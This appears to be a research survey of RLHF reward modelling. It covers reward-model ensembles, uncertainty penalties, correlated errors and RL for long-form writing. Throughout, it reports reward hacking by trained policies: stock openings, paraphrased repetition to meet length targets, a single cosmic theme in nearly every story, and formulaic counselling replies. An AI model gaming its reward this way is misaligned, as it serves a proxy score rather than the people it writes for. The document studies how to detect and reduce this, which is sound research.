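The researchers trained policies to write short summaries of Reddit posts, using a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. PaLM, an earlier Google model, provided the preference labels and judged the results. A policy trained on averaged weights won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model. Quality still fell eventually. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the drop but did not raise peak quality. They limited the ordinary ensemble to two members to save computing time, so the policy tests don't show how weight averaging compares with an ensemble of five or six.

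Other researchers reduce the resources an ensemble needs by letting its members share most of a network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one approach that gives a single network several scoring layers, and another that gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. It cites a comparison in which the adapters were more effective against reward hacking.

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) gets several scores from a single reward model. It scores each response under six differently worded instructions, running the scoring layer twelve times for each with different parts randomly switched off. The six instructions multiply the computation by six, but the twelve passes through the small scoring layer add only about 7% to the time. In a PPO test on AlpacaFarm instructions, with a 7B simulated rater, quality kept rising when PPO used the averaged score, but rose and then fell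 when it used an ordinary reward model. Xue also reports that PIRA is usually more accurate than WARM, but the version of WARM tested averages three checkpoints from one training run, a shortcut that Ramé and colleagues had tried and rejected because the checkpoints were too similar.

### The rules as one family

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with the ensemble's scores as samples of its possible values. They then imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the low values but pays a price, β, for each unit of KL divergence. The adversary can bring the expected reward, plus the price paid, down to

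R = −β log( average of e^(−rᵢ/β) )

When β is very large, shifting probability is too expensive and R approaches the mean. When β approaches 0, R approaches the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

R = μ − variance / (2β)

This is the variance penalty with w = 1/(2β). The table compares the two formulas for response B, whose scores are far from normally distributed.

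| β | w | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.04 | −8.50 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives B a reward of −8.5, though no reward model scored it below −0.1. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw with an example in which ten reward models split in a similar way. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 71% of the true variance when there are five scores.

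They also suggest using the policy's KL penalty coefficient as β, which would leave no extra number to tune, though they acknowledge that the two could differ. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they did not train a policy to test the idea. The suggestion looks risky at common settings. The coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would imply w = 50, a hundred times the weight that group used in the main best-of-n tests, and would give response B a reward of about −96.

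The derivation assumes that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they might be. Response C violates this assumption. For any β, the full formula gives C a reward between 1.9 and 2.0, because its result always lies between the lowest score and the mean.

### When reward models share errors

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models that each have an error variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors. The error in their mean score has a variance of

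σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Five reward models with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, five reduce it only to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². The equivalent number of independent reward models is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.5, this is 1.7 for five reward models and about two for a thousand.

Gao and colleagues' formula for selection on a noisy score can be used to estimate how much quality is lost when reward models make correlated errors. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and each reward model's error has a variance of 4. With one reward model, on average 20% of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects higher quality. Averaging the scores of five models raises that share to 56% if their errors are independent, but only to 29% if the pairwise correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5.

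The variance among the scores can't reveal ρ. Split each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own, with the parts independent of one another. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement doesn't depend on c, so reward models can agree closely while all being wrong if the shared part is large. They can also disagree widely while their mean is accurate, if the shared part is small. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a shared error from real quality. Response C would get the same scores if its true quality were 2.0 and the reward models were right. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as an exact answer check or human judgement.

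For best-of-n, they also limit how misleading the mean score can be. Let v be the variance of the mean's error. On average, the mean score of the selected response exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v log n)

plus any constant offset for the prompt. The selected response falls short of the best available one by at most twice this amount, on average. With σ² = 1 and 16 samples, the limit on the excess is 2.4 for one reward model, 1.8 for five with ρ = 0.5, and 1.1 for five with independent errors.

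The result assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If a search adapts to earlier scores, the errors must meet this condition at every step. PPO can break the condition by moving the policy towards text that the reward models score too highly, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary policy training.

Afrin and Shihab tested the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short worked solutions. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each rule combined the scores of five reward models to select one. On 120 test problems, the mean rule selected a correct solution 12 times, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty 13 times each, and the best single reward model 9 times. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct, and every rule missed most of these. The mean rule selected correct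 solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. These results support using an ensemble but not choosing one rule over another.

In another of their tests, four reward models had an effective number of only about 1.5, which implies an average error correlation of roughly 0.56. The true correlation may be lower because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four reward models.

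None of these experiments tests an ensemble on texts above 1,000 tokens, and the longest reported output limit is 256 tokens. It is therefore unknown how strongly reward models' errors correlate on essays or stories. Ensembles could help with the random part of the labelling error, which may be larger when people compare two long texts with different flaws. They would also need more compute, since five separate reward models have to process every long response.

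Every member of the ensemble would share other errors on long text because all members have the same limits on their input. Five reward models without access to a QuALITY story could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. If all five cut off a long document at the same point, they would all miss a contradiction after that point, and their scores could agree closely.

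## Stories and long documents

StoryReward, a reward model trained on pairs of stories, judged finished stories much better than general reward models did. That may not be enough for training, because the policy keeps writing new stories to raise its score. Recent training runs on stories, reports and other long documents show that rewards built for the task can bring large gains, but policies learned to exploit these rewards too. In the clearest case, nearly every story ended up with the same theme.

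All of these runs use GRPO or a close variant, and none is compared with a PPO run. GRPO gives every passage in a response the same credit, whereas PPO's value model might assign credit better or, over thousands of tokens, worse. Some of the runs also drop the KL penalty. Under PPO, quality could therefore fall after a different number of steps, and preventing the fall could require a penalty of a different strength. The evidence about rewards is more likely to apply to PPO, because if a reward model gives its highest scores to bad stories, any algorithm that raises the score can train a model to write them.

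### Three rewards for one long answer

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write documents of thousands of words without first fine-tuning it on example responses. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model trained only to predict text. They took real requests in English and Chinese from two collections of chatbot conversations and used another language model, QwQ-32B, to keep only those that called for a long, high-quality answer. Each output could run to 14,000 tokens. They set the KL penalty to zero, so only the clipping, the rewards and the short training run (150 steps for the final model) limited how far the policy moved.

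The first of their three rewards is for length. QwQ-32B reads each request and predicts a suitable range of word counts, from L_lower to L_upper. A response of n words then scores

n / L_lower if n is below L_lower

1 if n is within the range

(L_max − n) / (L_max − L_upper) if n is above L_upper

A request for a 3,000-word essay has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words. If L_max is 12,000 words (an invented value), an essay of 1,500 words scores 0.56 and one of 6,000 words scores 0.69. The score therefore penalizes doubling the requested length less than halving it. Any text within the range gets the full score, regardless of its content.

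The second reward comes from a reward model that Wu and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B with the Bradley–Terry loss on human preferences between responses to writing prompts. The model's score is meant to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and they acknowledge that it doesn't check facts in detail.

The third reward checks the format, which for most versions of the model is one planning section followed by one answer. It also penalises repetition, because the length reward creates a strong incentive to repeat. A policy that has written 1,500 good words and needs 2,700 can raise its length score from 0.56 to 1 by repeating most of them in slightly different words. The writing reward might fall, but it scores the whole text with one number, so a few duplicated paragraphs may barely change it. A separate penalty discourages repetition even when the writing reward doesn't fall.

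### Why the scores need a common scale

The three rewards have different units. The length reward runs from 0 to 1, while a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed range. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale each reward to run from −1 to 1 within the group of responses to the same prompt, compute a separate advantage from each, and average the three:

A = (A_length + A_write + A_format) / 3

The table shows the effect of the rescaling on three invented responses, leaving out format.

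| Response | Length | Writing | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 | 2.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.42 |

The writing scores differ by up to 3 points and the length scores by at most 0.4, so the plain average follows the writing scores and ranks B first, although B is 40% too short. After rescaling, C ranks first because it scores well on both. Wu and colleagues were mainly worried about the opposite case, in which length or format outweighs writing quality, and rescaling prevents that too.

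Like GRPO's rescaling of scores, it magnifies small differences. Once the policy has learned to hit the target length, a third of its reward may depend on differences that no reader would notice.

### The Elo gains

To track progress, Wu and colleagues built Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests. A judge compares the model's response to each request with those of six other models, and the win rates determine the model's Elo rating. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The table compares three versions of the model, all trained with the same three types of reward.

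| Version | Final Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | 668 |
| Plans before answering | 1221 |
| Plans, after further pretraining on books and reports | 1447 |

The first version started at about 200, so training with these rewards added more than 400 points. Planning and the extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens account for the next 779 points. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, both much larger, each rated 1343. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32B base model on synthetic long documents reached only 964.

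The weak point of the Arena-Write evaluation is that Qwen2.5-72B judged every comparison, and the writing reward model is a fine-tuned copy of it. If both models overrate the same features, a policy that exploits those features will gain in both reward and Elo, just as a policy could raise both the proxy and the gold score in Gao and colleagues' simulations. Qwen2.5-72B was also one of the six opponents.

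Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison on about 200 requests with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They excluded models from the judge's developer because judges tend to favour related models. LongWriter-Zero won more than 62% of comparisons against each of six strong models, counting a tie as half a win. Three human annotators compared it with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B and also preferred it overall, though they recorded more ties. These results make it unlikely that the gains come only from the shared base model.

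The case is weaker for stories. In Wu and colleagues' tests on WritingBench, which covers six kinds of writing, LongWriter-Zero had the highest average score but scored below DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B in literature and art. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later compared LongWriter-Zero with a newer release of DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmark. LongWriter-Zero scored 80.3 overall and 76.1 in literature and art, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.2 and 85.7.

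*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on stories alone. LongWriter-Zero came 13th of 14 on one set of prompts and last of 15 on another, where the 15 included human authors. Most of the other models were a year newer, which explains part of the result. But in both rankings it also came below a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, whose 32B version had been one of the six opponents on Arena-Write. Reports and fiction may need different rewards, and a single reward model for "writing" seems to have worked better for reports.

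### What the policy still exploited

In an appendix on limitations, Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking that they saw during training:

- The policy often used stock openings such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well with the writing reward model.
- It reached the target length by repeating earlier passages with small changes, despite penalties for overlapping sentences and phrases.
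- It added sophisticated-sounding terms where the text didn't need them, because the reward model slightly overrated such words.

They strengthened the format checks and repetition detection, and report that this greatly reduced the most common tricks but did not eliminate them. They don't say how often each trick occurred. Repetition is the most telling case because the policy learned to get around a penalty that had been in place since the design stage. An overlap measure easily catches copied sentences but is less reliable for paraphrases, so training with one can encourage the policy to paraphrase.

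### Other ways to score a long text

Several groups have replaced the single preference score with a more specific reward, such as one based on comparing each response with a reference answer. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter network that takes a reference answer and a new response and predicts the response's quality rating from 1 to 5. They used it to train 1.5B and 3B policies on requests whose reference answers average 185 words, and trained a second pair with a general 3B reward model.

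When the 3B policy was trained with the general reward model, its answers reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60. On the test prompts they averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the two policies almost equally, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5, but human raters gave the longer answers 2.55, the untrained model's answers 3.21 and the PrefBERT policy's answers 3.36. An automatic judge alone would have missed the failure. The human raters were four of the paper's authors, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. PrefBERT also had access to a reference answer, so it's unclear how much of its advantage came from training on long answers. A reference is also less useful for stories, which can be good in many ways.

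In ACE-RL, a large language model turns each request into a checklist of about five specific questions, some about what the user asked for and others about what the user probably expects. If someone wants a story with an O. Henry-style ending, one question might be whether the ending has an ironic twist. An 8B model then gives each item 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The final reward is the average of the checklist score and a length score. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7B policy this way, its WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 78.6, but it rose only to 70.3 when the same 8B model judged overall quality instead.

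They attribute the difference to the narrow spread of the overall judgements, which gave similar scores to good and bad responses. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which enlarges small gaps, so the more likely problem is that those gaps are mostly error. Specific questions may be easier for a small model to answer correctly. However, a checklist gives no credit for anything it leaves out, and a clumsy twist can satisfy the question about the ending as fully as a good one.

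A third approach has the reward model explain its choice. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a 32B model compares two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of each and then names the better one. Its choices matched those of professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size matched them on 54.1%, barely better than guessing.

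The group used each reward to train a 72B policy. Human judges preferred stories from the policy trained with the reasoning model in 66.8% of comparisons and those from the other policy in 20.9%. The first policy also used a different method of weighting rewards. When both policies used that method, the one trained with the reasoning model won 62.7% of the time, so the reward itself seems to matter. However, the training texts were novel excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, only a few hundred words of English. StoryReward's much better results on full stories also suggest that this Bradley–Terry model was a weak baseline.

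Turning pairwise comparisons into rewards loses some information. For each prompt, the method picks one response at random as a reference and gives every other response +1 if the reward model ranks it above the reference and −1 if it doesn't. If the reference is the best response in the group, all the others get −1, so the policy can't learn which of them are better.

In POLARIS, Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the trained reward model with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial language model, which scored each story on six strengths and ten faults. They trained a 9B policy on prompts for about 1,400 published stories of up to 4,000 words, and added the published story to each GRPO group as a high-scoring example. Rewards therefore still differ somewhat within the group when the policy's own stories all score about the same. The whole run cost just under $500.

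Blinded human readers preferred the trained policy to the original 9B model and rated it about equal to a 27B one. The policy also maintained its quality on requests for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times the longest it had trained on. It came third of 14 and fourth of 15 in the Elo rankings, but the human comparison is safer evidence because Gemini 3 Flash was the judge both in those rankings and during training. LongWriter-Zero's Arena-Write results have the same kind of overlap.

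The POLARIS reward includes two corrections for earlier failures. The researchers added a penalty for overwrought language after models trained to raise the scores for strengths began to write purple prose. They also found that short stories scored too well because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults. To correct this, they multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. A 1,000-word story written for a 4,000-word request therefore keeps half its reward. In both cases, someone had to notice the fault, describe it and change the reward by hand.

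### One theme for every prompt

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues first ran a story reward model without such corrections, then automated the corrections (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, preprint, October 2026). Most of the group work at Sword Health, a health-technology company.

The reward model came from LitBench, a public collection of story prompts and human preferences between stories, so it was trained for the task in the usual sense. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which its developer had already post-trained, and it trained on prompts from the same collection. Training ran for 200 steps, and at each step the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. This used 6,400 prompts, about half of the 12,414 available, so the failure didn't require many passes over the same data.

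Baldo and colleagues used EQ-Bench Creative Writing as their measure of true quality. In this benchmark, the policy writes 96 stories and a language model, GLM 5.2, scores each on 22 criteria. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by step 200.

By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues checked this on 971 prompts that the policy had not trained on. The collapse resembles the one in Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy, whose summaries all used the same few phrases. Baldo and colleagues saw it with a much larger policy, a reward model trained on stories and a KL term in the training loss.

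A reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories. A space epic may be a good response to one prompt, and the reward model scores it without seeing the other epics the policy has written. GRPO doesn't help, because it compares stories only with others written for the same prompt. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories with cosmic stakes, those stories win in group after group, and the policy learns to write them on every subject. A human judge who read fifty stories in a row would notice the repetition at once, but the comparisons used to train a reward model normally show only two.

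The policy's reasoning, which it wrote out before each story, also changed. The share of reasoning passages that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model didn't score the reasoning, so mentioning the forum didn't directly raise the reward, but it may have helped the policy produce the style of story that scored well.

### Penalties written during training

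Baldo and colleagues call their remedy Dynalize. It keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for faults that appear during training:

R = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the story triggers)

Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores and whether each story scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the high-scoring stories, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. It can propose a new penalty only if it finds the fault under at least two prompts, and a second check discards any proposal that repeats an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one new penalty to the list.

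A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list. A penalty is removed from the list if no story in a step triggers it. GLM 5.2 is a large model, but it runs in the background while training continues, so it doesn't hold up the policy. Checking every story takes additional compute.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 points means people would prefer the higher-scoring story about 62% of the time. One 0.5-point penalty can therefore cancel a modest advantage in score, and five can cancel a 2.5-point advantage, which corresponds to a 92% preference. The version of GRPO in these runs doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty subtracts the same number of points in every group. Baldo and colleagues used the same penalty weight for stories and counselling, although the two reward models' scores may differ in spread.

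The method found 15 distinct faults in the stories. The first, at step 10, was dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts itself. Later penalties covered stories that run far past their natural ending, villains who change sides after one short speech, and twists revealing that the hero's terrible mistake had secretly saved lives. The penalty closest to the "galactic" theme, from step 40, targets stakes that grow to planetary or cosmic scale, such as a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.

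The results below include the counselling task, which uses a different benchmark. Story scores run from 0 to 100, and counselling scores run from 1 to 6.

| Task and reward | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

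With penalties, the story score still fell 1.6 points after its peak, compared with 4.1 points without them. At step 200, the run with penalties scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have recovered 4.1 of those points, so the penalties added 1.6 points beyond perfect early stopping. They also work without the developer having to know where the peak is.

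GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the stories on the benchmark. A policy that avoids the faults GLM 5.2 penalizes should score higher when the same model is the judge, so the improvement from 58.9 to 62.1 may be overstated. The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 doesn't have this problem, because GLM 5.2 wasn't used to train that policy, but it still rests on one automatic judge. The paper reports no human ratings of the stories and doesn't compare Dynalize with simpler measures, such as a stronger KL penalty or a fixed list of penalties from the start.

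Like the reward model, the judge that applies the penalties reads only one story at a time. It can penalise cosmic stakes as a fault in a particular story, but it can't penalise a theme for appearing too often across stories. GLM 5.2 does read several stories together when it looks for new faults, so it can first detect a repeated pattern at that stage.

### Counselling and the retrained reward model

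In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation between a counsellor and a client. The reward model was again trained for the task, this time on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the benchmark, MindEval, one language model plays the client and another rates the conversation.

Training on the reward model alone produced formulaic replies. The share that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended with a question offering two options. In one example, a client says his wife made him smile that day because they had ice cream after her dental appointment. The policy trained on the reward model alone responds with a question about what she was like "on that first date". The policy trained with penalties responds with a question about whether the ice cream place was special.

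"Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until the list included a penalty for it. Dynalize can react to a habit only after the policy has picked it up, and common habits continued at a low rate until training ended. Over 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies had at least one listed fault, and the average was more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two for the Dynalize policy. This comparison is biased towards Dynalize because its policy was trained against the same list and judge.

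Baldo and colleagues had two more language models rate the same conversations, but not the stories. In both sets of ratings, quality fell when training used the reward model alone, and the policy trained with penalties ended with higher quality. The counselling result therefore depends less on GLM 5.2. But the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the test. The story prompts and their reward model are public, and the group has promised to release its code once a venue accepts the paper.

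Longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. When the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client, the reward model's input included the earlier replies, so repeated openings were detectable. The reward score still rose while the MindEval score peaked and then fell, and several of the same faults returned.

To teach the reward model about these faults, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same message triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, trained a new reward model, and started again.

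The new reward model failed in the same way. As the score climbed, MindEval rose and then fell. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict the failure, since it was 78.5% before and 78.6% after. Dynalize found 15 faults with the new reward model and again did better than training without penalties.

Baldo and colleagues describe these faults as mostly different from the first set and conclude that a policy will find new weaknesses once the old ones are gone. But some of the old weaknesses seem to have remained, since both lists of faults include "stacked multi-part questions" and replies that restate the client's words at length or explain the clinical reasons for a suggestion. The retraining may have been too weak to remove these preferences.

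One new fault on the second list is replying with a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", that ends a conversation without warmth. Most of the penalties behind the new training pairs were for some kind of padding, so the retrained reward model may have learned to overrate brevity. Fein and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection in reward models whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

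The experiment tested one round of retraining, with labels from a language model. It didn't test having psychologists compare the policy's latest replies every few dozen steps and updating the reward model after each round. That would be closer to the repeated updates that Gao and colleagues' formula favours, but much more expensive.
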